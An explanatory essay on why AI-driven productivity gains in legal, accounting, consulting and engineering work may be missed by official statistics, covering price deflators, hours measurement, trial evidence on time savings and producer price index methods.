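# Why AI productivity gains in professional services may be invisible in official statistics

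## From a client's bill to a productivity figure

Professional services are legal, accounting, consulting, engineering, architectural and similar expert work that firms sell to clients. Most of them belong to sector 54 of the North American Industry Classification System. Statistical offices publish estimates of labour productivity, or output per hour of work, for these industries. Because the output of a lawyer or consultant is hard to measure directly, the offices estimate it from the fees clients pay and an index of price changes.

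AI tools have begun to do part of this work, and a single job shows why the indirect method matters. Suppose a law firm used to spend ten hours reviewing a commercial contract, and with an AI tool the same lawyers finish a review of the same standard in five. They now produce twice as much per hour on that task. What the official figures will record depends on factors unrelated to how well the tool works: what the firm charges afterwards, how the statistical office tracks the price of legal work, what the lawyers do with the five spare hours, and whether the client is a company or a family.

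Flat official productivity would not by itself show that the statistics are wrong, even if professionals report large savings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects factors older than generative AI. If they are right, there is not yet much for the statistics to miss. Mismeasurement is a competing explanation, though both could be partly true.

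### Output without a natural count

When an industry produces something countable, statisticians can measure its output by counting. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes US productivity figures, uses Postal Service reports of pieces and weight to measure mail output, and data from the Geological Survey and the Energy Information Administration to measure mining output.

Legal advice has no standard unit to count. The number of contracts reviewed would be a poor measure because a contract may run to four pages or four hundred, and the client is paying for a judgement about risk, which varies with the deal and the people on the other side. Audits, bridge designs and reorganisation plans raise the same difficulty, since this year's jobs are never quite the same product as last year's. For these industries, BLS therefore takes the change in what clients paid and removes the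 part that comes from price changes.

Nominal output is what an industry's clients paid, in current money. Dividing it by a price index, the deflator, gives real output, the official estimate of how much the industry produced. The calculation chapter of BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the bureau's handbook of methods, defines labour productivity as the ratio of real output to total hours worked. Economists care mostly about change, so it helps to write these steps in relatives. A relative is this year's value divided by last year's, so 1.05 means a rise of 5 percent.

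productivity relative = (receipts relative / price relative) / hours relative

For small changes the divisions become subtractions: productivity growth is roughly growth in receipts, minus growth in prices, minus growth in hours.

If an industry's receipts rise 5 percent while its hours stay the same, and the price of comparable work rises 3 percent, real output is 1.05 / 1.03, or 1.019, times its earlier level, and productivity has grown 1.9 percent. If the price index wrongly shows a 5 percent rise, measured real output is 1.05 / 1.05, or 1, times its earlier level, and measured productivity growth is zero. Overstating price growth by two points therefore lowers measured productivity growth by about two points. Nothing later in the calculation corrects the error, because the data on receipts and hours contain no information about what a comparable job would have cost.

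An error in receipts or hours would affect the productivity figure just as directly. But receipts are what clients actually paid, whereas a statistical office has to construct the price of "the same" contract review.

Errors of this size matter because the growth rates are small. In 2025, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), the output of US engineering firms grew 2.6 percent and their hours 2.8 percent, so labour productivity fell 0.2 percent. If the price index for engineering had risen one percentage point less, productivity would have risen by about 0.8 percent. Long-run productivity growth in engineering is also low, at 1.1 percent a year since 1987 by BLS's estimate. The BLS deflator for the industry rose about 3.0 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to the *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* series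 in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If a third of that price increase actually reflected better or faster engineering, true productivity growth would be nearly double the published rate.

### Who does which part

*An Integrated BEA/BLS Production Account* (Fraumeni, Harper and colleagues, 2006) describes how three American agencies share the work. The Census Bureau collects dollar figures such as sales, and BLS collects prices, employment and pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) combines these and other sources into nominal and real output for each industry and for the whole economy, whose total output is gross domestic product (GDP). BLS then estimates productivity from all three agencies' data.

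A law firm's fees therefore enter the statistics through Census surveys of service businesses, and its prices enter through the producer price index, for which BLS asks firms what they charge. The contract review would fall under an index for business and commercial legal services, which BLS started at 100 in December 2014. FRED publishes the monthly figures under *Producer Price Index by Industry*.

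According to the data-sources chapter of BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the bureau starts its count of hours with an employer survey of hours paid, uses a second survey to remove paid leave, and uses a household survey to add the unpaid overtime of salaried staff. The household survey also supplies the hours of the unincorporated self-employed, a group that matters in professions with many partnerships. None of these sources is a firm's timesheet, so billable hours, which fell from ten to five on the contract review, do not enter the official count.

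Because the work is split between agencies, they sometimes publish different measures for the same industry. Fraumeni and colleagues explain that the source data are inadequate for full consistency and that the agencies fill the gaps with different assumptions. A change at one agency can also end a series at another. In June 2026 the BLS notice *Publication Changes for Selected Series* announced that the bureau would discontinue everything except employment and hours for accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms, because its source data had changed. BLS therefore still publishes these firms' hours but no longer the output needed to calculate their productivity. In the tables it released that August for 30 selected service industries, engineering is the only one listed under professional and technical services.

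In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) collects receipts, prices and hours and also compiles GDP. This avoids rival estimates from different agencies, but the ONS still needs a price index.

### Gross output, value added and total factor productivity

Official statistics define "output" in more than one way, and the choice affects which industry gets the credit for an AI tool. The broadest measure is gross output, which BLS's *Technical notes* define as sales, receipts and other operating income, plus commodity taxes and changes in inventories. For a law firm, that is essentially its fees. For single industries, BLS uses a slightly narrower measure, sectoral output, which leaves out sales between establishments in the same industry. This avoids double-counting the fee when one law firm pays another for local advice.

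Value added is an industry's output minus the energy, materials and services it buys from other producers. The value added of all industries sums to GDP. A firm that earns $10 million in fees and spends $3 million on rent, software, research databases and outside specialists has gross output of $10 million and value added of $7 million. If it then buys a $200,000 AI subscription and its fees don't change, its gross output stays at $10 million, its value added falls to $6.8 million, and the $200,000 becomes part of the software company's output. BLS uses value added for large sectors such as nonfarm business and sectoral output for detailed industries, so the headline figure and the engineering figure are based on different measures of output.

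Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in inputs does not explain. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) counts five inputs for each industry: capital, labour, energy, materials and purchased services. BLS combines them by weighting the growth of each by its share of costs. Suppose a firm's real output grows 3 percent while its hours and other inputs stay the same, except for purchased services, which grow 5 percent because it has subscribed to an AI tool. If those services are a fifth of its costs, they account for one percentage point of the output growth, so labour productivity rises 3 percent but total factor productivity rises only 2 percent.

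Both measures start from the same real output, so any error in the deflator affects both. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that total factor productivity, because it is a residual, gives little insight into what caused the gain.

Gains in professional work sometimes reach these figures. Total factor productivity contributed more to US business output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and BLS attributes the improvement largely to professional and technical services, whose contribution rose by 0.2 percentage points. Much of that period came before generative AI was widely used, so the improvement is poor evidence about AI.

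### Where the contract review can drop out

The gain can disappear first in the figure for hours worked. If the review takes five hours instead of ten, but the lawyers work the same week and spend the saved time on tasks that bring in no extra fees, the industry's total hours don't fall and neither output nor productivity changes. The count of hours may also be wrong. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that the ONS had relied on the working time people reported in its Labour Force Survey, which increasingly overstated average hours. A new method that combines several sources puts growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 at 1.3 percent a year, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.7. The old hours estimates had hidden almost half of the decade's productivity growth, an error unrelated to AI or price indices. The corrected figures so far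 cover only the whole economy, but Taylor promises an industry breakdown in the spring.

If the hours do fall, recorded output depends on the price index. A firm that bills by the hour will charge about half as much for the review, which should be recorded as a halved price and unchanged output. But an index that follows the hourly rate will show no change in price, so the smaller bill will count as less legal work. Coyle and Poquiz warn of this sort of outcome, in which faster legal services could lower recorded output even though clients are served as well as before, or better.

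The problem is most extreme in government, private households and nonprofit institutions, whose output national accountants estimate mainly from staff pay. BLS excludes these from its business-sector figures because output measured this way moves with the inputs by definition and tends to imply little or no productivity growth.

Changes in quality are even harder to measure. The AI-assisted review might catch a liability clause that a tired associate would have missed. In principle, statisticians should count that as more output by lowering the price index to reflect the improvement. In practice, Coyle and Poquiz note, they make such adjustments more often for goods like cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. An opinion on a contract has no feature like engine size that they can compare. Quality can also fall, and a review that is faster because it is more careless would still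 count as a full review.

AI can also move work across the production boundary, which separates activity that the national accounts count as output from activity they leave out, such as most unpaid work. If a company stops sending contracts to a law firm and has its own staff review them with an AI tool, the work stays within the economy's measured production but disappears from the legal industry's receipts. If a family checks a lease with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer, the review drops out of the accounts almost entirely, because there is no legal fee and the family's time isn't counted.

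When statisticians add up industries to get GDP, an error in one industry's output can cancel out or carry through to the total. Most contract reviews are intermediate purchases, services that one business buys in order to produce something else. If the legal price index rises too fast, the law industry's measured real output is too low. But statisticians deflate the client's legal bills with the same index, so the client seems to have used fewer legal services than it did, and its measured real value added is too high by a matching amount. GDP is then about right, while the industry figures are wrong. When the buyer is a household, a government or a foreign customer, or when the fee counts as part of an investment, no second error offsets the first, and GDP is too low.

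## How much time AI saves in professional work, and what happens to recorded hours

Randomised trials show that AI tools speed up individual professional tasks, usually by 10% to 40%. Surveys and payroll records that cover whole workplaces show much smaller savings, typically a few percent of working time, and no fall in recorded hours so far.

### Trials on legal, accounting and consulting tasks

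The best evidence comes from law. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI on legal analysis, in which law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Two experiments from 2023, one on professional writing and one on consultants at Boston Consulting Group, had already found that early chatbots saved a lot of time.

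*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with two newer tools: OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that plans its response before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that each of 127 law students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations. The researchers could therefore compare the same people working with and without AI.

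LawSites (2025), a legal technology publication, reported that on five of the six tasks, Vincent cut completion time by 14 to 37 percent and o1-preview by 12 to 28 percent. Quality also improved on four tasks, by 8 to 15 percent with Vincent and 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview. Neither tool improved the quality of the nondisclosure agreement, the only transactional task and the one most like the contract work that businesses buy.

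Schwarcz and colleagues report a larger headline figure, a productivity gain of 50 to 130 percent on five tasks. Cutting a task's time by 37 percent raises output per hour by only 59 percent if quality stays the same. The top of that range therefore presumably also reflects better work, but only the time saving can affect recorded hours.

The gains also depended on how students used AI. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to work through. Having AI highlight the text cut their time by 30 percent without lowering quality, while AI summaries made no difference. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students in which AI improved the synthesis of legal materials by 50 to 70 percent and made it quicker. When everyone then used AI to revise a memo, some of the strongest drafts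 got worse. All these participants were students doing set assignments, and experienced practising lawyers may gain less.

The evidence on accountants is weaker. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), quoted at length in the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), combined surveys with data from a company that sells AI accounting software. Among 277 accountants, those who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't, and the heaviest users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. They also logged 21 percent more billable hours, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* If both percentages describe the same people, they logged about a fifth fewer billable hours per client.

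But these accountants chose whether to use AI, and those with many clients may have had more reason to adopt it. In that case, part of the 55 percent difference existed before they started using it. Choi and Xie also ran a small pilot that assigned the tool at random, and the participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This supports a real gain on bookkeeping tasks but doesn't establish its size.

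The best recent trial in consulting is Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating vendor contracts, using one of 13 language models or none. Base pay per task was fixed, so earnings per minute measured speed. AI raised them by 81 percent, which corresponds to cutting the time per task by roughly 45 percent. Expert graders also scored the AI-assisted work 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Each year of model progress reduced task time by about 8 percent.

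Almost all of Merali's gain came from analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the effect on speed was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so the results probably understate what the models could do. The tasks also took 26 minutes on average, while consulting projects take months.

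Professional expertise seems to reduce the benefit in design work too. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a design tool made by their employer, Figma, on 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Among participants who finished, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time, and the managers gained more than the designers.

The wider literature reports similar results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that generative AI reliably speeds up writing, including legal writing, but has mixed effects on quality. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on how faster tasks affect whole workflows, cites gains of 20 to 60 percent in randomised trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people do their ordinary jobs.

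Nearly all these participants used chatbots or research tools. Newer AI agents can attempt a whole legal matter. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that, on a benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey, the share of matters on which the best system met every requirement rose from about 7 percent in May 2026 to 25 percent in October. The three work for micro1, which does not sell legal products or services but publishes rival benchmarks. In a separate evaluation, the best plain model met about 83 percent of the individual requirements.

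When a model scores 83 percent, a lawyer still has to find out which requirements it missed. If a matter has ten independent requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 0.83, it meets all ten only 16 percent of the time.

### What whole workplaces show

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have the best data on what happens outside the laboratory. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that include accountants, legal professionals and financial advisers. They linked the answers to monthly government records and compared AI users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT. Earnings and recorded hours changed no differently for users than for non-users, even among people who used AI daily, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

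One reason may be that AI saved little time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average saving of 3 percent in the first version of their study. The records also end in December 2024, so they don't cover the agents of 2026.

American surveys give figures of similar size. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* cites estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI users save 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 1.4 percent of hours across the whole workforce. The Decoder also describes a six-month randomised trial of Microsoft's AI assistant with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 companies. In the later months, active users spent about two hours a week less on email and worked less after hours, but the researchers found no clear sign that they moved that time to other tasks.

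Evidence from managers is less consistent. In February 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. A European study by Aldasoro and colleagues, summarised in The Decoder, found that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by 4 percent on average, with larger gains at bigger firms and those that had already invested in software, data and training. Many companies don't measure the productivity of knowledge work, so managers who saw no improvement may have missed a gain of a few percent.

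### Why a faster task frees so little of the week

Checking AI output uses up some of the time it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it through, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the errors for someone else to deal with.

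Published speed figures can differ enormously depending on whether they include the time experts spend reviewing and redoing AI work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it said the best models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper's own speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 once an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails. That is a time saving of 11 to 28 percent, close to the range in the legal trial.

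Lijo also works out how long a sensible worker should spend checking:

checking time = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − r)

Here q is the share of AI drafts that contain a serious error, k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, r is the number of minutes it takes to repair it, and c is the loss, in minutes, if the error goes uncorrected. If q is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time. With k at 5 minutes, r at 10 and c at 600, q₀ is about 0.85 percent. A model that makes a serious error in 10 percent of drafts then needs about 12 minutes of checking per draft, and a model that makes one in 1 percent of drafts needs less than a minute.

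Better models should therefore save a lot of checking time, but high stakes reduce the saving. If a missed error means losing 100 hours instead of ten, as could easily happen with a badly worded liability clause, q₀ falls to about 0.08 percent, and the model that errs in 1 percent of drafts again needs 12 minutes of checking. The formula describes an idealised worker. Lijo tested the idea using AI reviewers instead of people, and they tended to check either everything or almost nothing.

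Bottlenecks further reduce the time saved. *Queue & AI* argues that AI has moved the bottleneck from producing work to verifying it. If associates review contracts in half the time but one partner still has to approve every review, the drafts pile up and clients get their answers little sooner. The paper adds that AI shortens the average job but makes very long jobs more common, and these delay every job queued behind them.

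AI's time savings probably shrink most because it helps with only some of the work. If it cuts research and drafting time by 30 percent, and a lawyer spends a fifth of the week on those tasks, the saving is 6 percent of the week, before accounting for checking or bottlenecks. Some work is off limits to AI altogether. Zhang and colleagues note that clients can restrict AI in their instructions to outside lawyers, and that firms may need a client's consent before using it on confidential material.

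AI also creates work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks in their survey involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Legal professionals mentioned writing their organisation's AI policy, which takes hours that no client pays for.

AI does produce a gain that official statistics could miss, but in the data up to 2025 it looks closer to a few percent of working time than to the 30 or 40 percent found in the better trials. A few percent still matters in industries such as engineering, where long-run productivity growth is about 1 percent a year.

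### How the statistics count professionals' hours

Whether that gain appears in official productivity depends partly on the hours figure. Many associates and accountants receive a salary that covers a standard week, whether they work 40 hours or 60. A payroll survey of hours paid doesn't count the extra 20 hours, so it wouldn't show a drop to 18 if AI saved two of them. For those hours and the hours of partners in unincorporated firms, BLS relies on what people report in the household survey.

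BLS used to measure professionals' hours much more crudely. In 2004, it explained that its industry figures for services held supervisors' average weekly hours constant, so their total hours changed only when employment changed. The payroll survey did not then collect supervisors' hours, and BLS's *Construction of average weekly hours in detailed industries* sets out a later method of estimating them. The bureau has since moved to payroll data that cover all employees. But unpaid overtime also matters for salaried staff who supervise nobody. According to BLS, salaried production and nonsupervisory employees make up about 24 percent of all employees, and salaried staff in supervisory and other nonproduction jobs make up 14 percent.

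If AI shortens a salaried lawyer's week, the official figures can reflect it only through the household survey. A 3 percent saving on a 50-hour week is an hour and a half, and someone who used to report "about 50 hours" may well do so again. Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of no change in hours in Denmark may have a similar weakness, because a salaried worker's recorded hours probably follow the contract more closely than the actual working day. The finding is therefore better evidence that firms didn't cut jobs or contracted hours than that employees didn't work shorter days.

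### Where a saved hour goes

Ten lawyers who each work 50 hours a week work 500 hours in all. If AI saves 5 percent of that time, or 25 hours, the effect on official productivity depends on what the lawyers do with those hours. The table assumes the price index is correct, so extra paid work counts as extra output.

| What happens to the 25 hours | Official hours | Real output | Output per hour |
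|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyers do more paid client work | 500 | up 5.3% | up 5.3% |
| The time turns into slack or unbilled extras at the office | 500 | unchanged | unchanged |
| The lawyers go home earlier and report it | 475 | unchanged | up 5.3% |
| The lawyers go home earlier and report the same week as before | 500 | unchanged | unchanged |
| The firm employs fewer lawyers | 475 | unchanged | up 5.3% |

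Official statistics capture the gain most easily when firms cut staff, because employers know how many people they pay. If workers use the saved time for more client work, hours stay the same and the gain appears only if output is measured correctly. If the saved time becomes slack, as with the contract review, neither the hours figure nor the output figure changes.

Evidence on slack is limited, partly because workers have reasons to hide it. As The Decoder notes, someone who admits that a five-hour task now takes three risks being given more work. In a Danish survey that allowed multiple answers, 85 percent of chatbot users said they had moved saved time to other job tasks, about 30 percent said they had spent more of it on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they had taken more breaks or leisure. But clients may not pay for those other tasks. An associate who spends a saved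 hour reading another set of precedents does something useful, but the fee and the hours stay the same.

Accountants may be using the time AI saves to do more client work. Choi and Xie believe AI turned "previously non-productive time into client-facing work," according to CFO Dive. Official hours include both kinds of time, so an accountant's measured hours would not change, but the firm's receipts would rise.

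There is little sign yet that firms are cutting staff. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in employment between Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. Jobs for young workers in AI-exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as they have in the United States, but firms that had adopted AI did not drive the Danish decline. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of lawyers employed in American law firms in 2024 was 4.1 percent above its 2010–2019 trend. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the transition to come later.

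### What law firms mean by productivity

Law firms publish productivity figures that measure almost the opposite of what an economist would expect. In the legal business, productivity traditionally means the average number of hours worked per lawyer. *Q1 2026 LFFI analysis* (Chan, 2026), a commentary on the Thomson Reuters Law Firm Financial Index, reports that this measure fell 0.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

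If a law firm measures "productivity" by the hours its lawyers record, the figure rises when the same work takes longer. When a contract review takes five hours instead of ten, labour productivity in the official sense, output per hour, doubles on that job. The firm's figure falls if no other work fills the gap. If new work does fill it, the figure stays the same, although the lawyer is producing more.

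Hours per lawyer fell 0.4 percent in early 2026, probably because firms hired slightly faster than their work grew, not because of AI. Demand, which the index counts in hours, grew 2.7 percent in the same quarter, so the number of lawyers must have grown by about 3 percent.

Chan suggests that firms watch fees worked per lawyer instead, which is hours multiplied by rates before any write-offs. That measure kept rising. It is closer to what the official statistics measure because it reflects the value of the work and not just the time, but it goes up whenever a firm raises its rates, even if the lawyers do the same work.

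The 100 American law firms with the highest revenue took in 13 percent more in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, while billable hours rose 0.1 percent at the 50 of them for which Thomson Reuters has data. Hourly rates rose about 9 percent. Hours per lawyer changed little at these firms. Whether official productivity rose depends on how much of the extra revenue statisticians attribute to higher prices.

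## How statistical offices price legal, accounting and consulting work

To separate a price rise from extra work, a statistical office ordinarily prices the same item at two different times. The *Eurostat-OECD Methodological Guide for Developing Producer Price Indices for Services* (2014) illustrates the method with a standard-class hire car, one to two years old, that a customer picks up at one address in Cincinnati and leaves at another a day later. The hire firm sells that package every month, so the statistician can ask for the charge each time and treat any difference as a change in price.

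Law firms rarely sell the same advice twice. If a statistical office asks a firm for the price of "advice on a merger", this year's answer will refer to a different deal from last year's. If the office specifies the deal closely enough to prevent this, the firm may never sell the same thing again. Quality is also hard to measure. Eurostat and OECD ask whether a one-hour haircut is better or worse than a two-hour one, and the same question applies to a contract review.

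Statistical offices therefore price something close to the service: a contract that repeats, an imaginary job, or an hour of a professional's time. A gain in whatever they keep fixed from one period to the next cannot show up in the price.

### Work that repeats

Statistical offices can use contract pricing for professional work that recurs. The firm picks a long-running contract with a named client and reports its price each period, while the client, the service and the quantity stay the same. If an office-cleaning contract drops from five visits a week to three, the statistician adjusts the price for the smaller service. The method fails for a three-year engineering project, because the engineers deliver a different phase of it each quarter. It can also overstate inflation when a firm wins a client with a steep discount and later returns to its usual price. Eurostat and the OECD advise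 leaving such introductory prices out.

Accounting suits this approach better than law because companies need an audit and a tax return every year. Statistics Canada asks accounting firms what they invoiced the same client for the same engagement in two consecutive years, and how much of the difference reflects a change in the service. In its example, the invoice rises from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, and the firm judges that $50,000 of the increase paid for additional service. The price relative is then (1,200,000 − 50,000) / 1,100,000 = 1.045, a rise of 4.5 percent.

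The Canadian index is unusually solid because it uses real invoices. But firms typically estimate the change in service between two years by comparing the hours they worked in each, so hours still affect the index through this adjustment. The index excludes one-off jobs such as forensic accounting.

Where firms sell large numbers of nearly identical items, statisticians can calculate a unit value, which is revenue divided by quantity. British businesses once paid £300 million in a quarter for 14 billion minutes of local calls, or 2.14 pence a minute. Seven quarters later they paid 1.52 pence, so the index fell from 100 to 71. This method holds only the category constant, which suits local calls because one minute is much like another. Legal opinions vary far more, so a fall in their average price might only mean that clients had asked easier questions. Japan does use unit values for auditing,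 but the unit is an hour of the auditor's time.

Other professionals charge a percentage of a value, such as the sale price of a home. The statistical office tracks both the percentage and the value, and holds the type of case constant. An estate agent who charges 2 percent earns $3,640 on a $182,000 flat and $3,520 if comparable flats now sell for $176,000, so the price of the agent's service has fallen 3.3 percent. In Germany, a legal scale of fees sets prices for almost 90 percent of revenue in tax consultancy, so the Federal Statistical Office calculates those fees itself instead of asking firms for their prices. It does this for a detailed set of model cases, which it designs using tax statistics and a survey of the firms. The time an adviser spends on a case has no effect on the index.

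### Pricing an imaginary job

For work that is nearly always unique, the manual recommends model pricing. The firm describes a representative job, often one it completed recently, and reports each period what it would charge to do that job now. Only the job is held constant, so the hours, staff pay, overheads and profit margin can all change.

One example in the manual is an engineering job on a multi-use building. The engineers check the soil, test the concrete and inspect the masonry. The job takes 57 hours across six categories of work, at rates between $40 and $80 an hour, for a total of $2,590. Each period, the firm re-estimates both the rates and the hours the same work would require. If a job that used to need 1,000 engineer hours now needs 930, the firm has to report 930. If a firm carries the old hours forward, Eurostat and the OECD classify the method as time-based pricing rather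 than model pricing, regardless of what the form is called.

Model pricing is hard to do properly because a busy firm has to prepare a realistic quote for a job that no client has ordered, and the easiest answer is to repeat last quarter's figure. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) contacts firms whose prices have not changed for several periods. Ireland's statistical office let law firms choose between hourly rates, model pricing and contract pricing. Some firms that chose model or contract pricing had trouble keeping the service constant, so the office put the survey's design under review.

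The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) 2007 factsheet *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services* describes the method for consultants fairly completely. When a consulting firm joins the sample, BLS selects several of its real contracts. Each contract fixes the service and shows how many hours each type of consultant worked. The firm reports its billing rate for each type, and multiplying hours by rates gives a total charge.

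Where it can, BLS then reduces that total to reflect discounts, using the realisation rate: the fees the firm received for the project as a share of what it would have received for all the hours worked at full rates. Each month the firm updates its hourly rates, the realisation rate it would expect on the same contract, and the travel and other expenses it would bill. If the contract includes a success fee, the firm also estimates what it would earn for reaching the agreed target.

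Suppose a contract took 20 hours of a partner's time at $500 an hour and 100 hours of an analyst's time at $200 an hour, for a full charge of $30,000. With a realisation rate of 90 percent and $3,000 of expenses, the price is $30,000 × 0.9 + $3,000, which is also $30,000. If both hourly rates rise 4 percent and nothing else changes, the price rises 3.6 percent to $31,080.

BLS normally keeps the hours fixed, but if the job now needs a different number, it updates them and records the result as a change in price. If an AI tool cuts the analyst's time from 100 hours to 50, the price in this example becomes $21,720, and the index falls by about 28 percent instead of rising by 3.6 percent. The index captures this fall only if the person who fills in the form each month knows that the job has become quicker and reports it.

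BLS treats executive search differently, because recruiters usually charge a percentage of the first-year pay of the executive they place. The search firm estimates what percentage it would charge if a similar company hired a similar executive this month, and what that executive would earn.

### Pricing an hour

The most common alternative is to price staff time instead of the whole job. In the simplest version, the firm reports its charge-out rates, the amounts it bills for an hour of each grade of staff. The statistician combines these rates using a fixed mix of hours, so that a firm that puts more partners on its cases doesn't appear to have raised its prices.

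European price statistics for legal services are based mostly on the price of time. When the manual appeared, Finland surveyed hourly charge-out rates, Poland relied mainly on charge-out rates, and Sweden used average invoiced rates for part-owners and three levels of associate. The French index for lawyers had seven components. Five measured the price of time and carried 81 percent of the weight, and the other two used the prices of actual services or of services to identified customers.

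Hourly rates are practical to use because firms already know them, the questionnaire is short, and the method works even for a job that will never be repeated. But, as with the contract review, the index does not capture lawyers getting more done in each hour. Eurostat and OECD accept that hourly rates may give accurate results over short periods, but warn that the risk of bias grows over longer ones.

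However, the manual's chapter on legal services, by British and Austrian authors, argued that information technology had not changed lawyers' work enough to alter the relationship between input and output, and that increasingly complex law might cancel any efficiency gains. That view was defensible in 2014, but it is harder to hold now that trials have found that AI cuts the time for some legal tasks by a tenth to a third.

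Statistical offices have to be careful with firms' published rates, because clients often negotiate lower ones. The offices deal with discounts in two main ways, as British and Dutch practice shows.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sends law firms a questionnaire each quarter. It reprices the hours that each grade of staff worked in the base period at the firm's current standard rates, which gives £180,000 in a published example. It then divides what the firm actually billed in the current quarter by what that quarter's hours would have brought in at standard rates. In the example the ratio is 0.982, so clients paid 1.8 percent less than the standard rates. Multiplying £180,000 by the unrounded ratio gives a price of £176,747.

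index = (base-period hours × current standard rates × realisation ratio) / base-period price

The base-period price was £165,000, so the index is 176,747 / 165,000, or 1.07. Without the adjustment for discounts it would have been 1.09. The calculation handles discounts well, but it uses base-period hours however long the same work takes today, though the ONS does ask firms whether their productivity has changed.

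In Britain, larger accountancy firms report their standard rates, hours billed by grade and total billings for audit, bookkeeping and tax work. Smaller firms report the fees they charge for regular services, so the British index can measure prices quite differently for two firms that prepare the same kind of accounts.

Statistics Netherlands uses realised hourly rates instead of standard ones. It asks firms for their fee income and hours by type and grade of staff, then divides income by hours, so the rate already reflects any discount. In the manual's engineering example, an experienced draughtsman brought in €147,991 over 2,980 hours in the base period, or about €50 an hour, and €100,200 over 1,809 hours in a later period, or about €55 an hour, a rise of roughly 12 percent. The consultant-engineer's rate fell by about 10 percent, from €79.60 to €71.70.

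Some of the movement in realised rates may be spurious. A realised rate averages all the work done by a grade of staff, so it can rise because they took on more lucrative work, even if the firm charged every client the same as before. Dutch accountants also sometimes record hours long before the client pays, so a quarter's income and hours don't always relate to the same work.

The Dutch office uses this method for accountants and hourly rates for lawyers. It originally asked all notaries to price standard services, but the larger practices turned out to charge by the hour. Since 2006 those practices have reported realised hourly rates instead, while the smaller ones have continued to price standard services.

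When a firm cannot supply billing rates but knows what it pays its staff, statisticians can estimate the price of an hour's work by multiplying the average hourly wage by the ratio of the firm's revenue to its wage bill. If the wage rises from €40 to €45 while the ratio falls from 2.00 to 1.90, the estimated price rises from €80 to €85.50. Wages rise 12.5 percent but the price rises only 6.9 percent, because the firm earns less revenue per euro of pay.

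To build an input-cost index, a statistical office adds up the prices of what producers buy, mostly labour, and uses the total in place of a price for what they sell. The office doesn't observe what clients paid, so margins can shrink and work can speed up without affecting the index.

### American lawyers and accountants

BLS began publishing a producer price index for law offices in December 1996. According to Eurostat and OECD, the index uses a hybrid of model pricing and charge-out rates. A law firm supplies a real project and the hours each person billed on it (partner 1, attorney 1, legal assistant 1 and so on). It then regularly updates the hourly rates and any flat fees, while each person's hours stay fixed. For standard services such as writing a will, BLS follows the price of the service.

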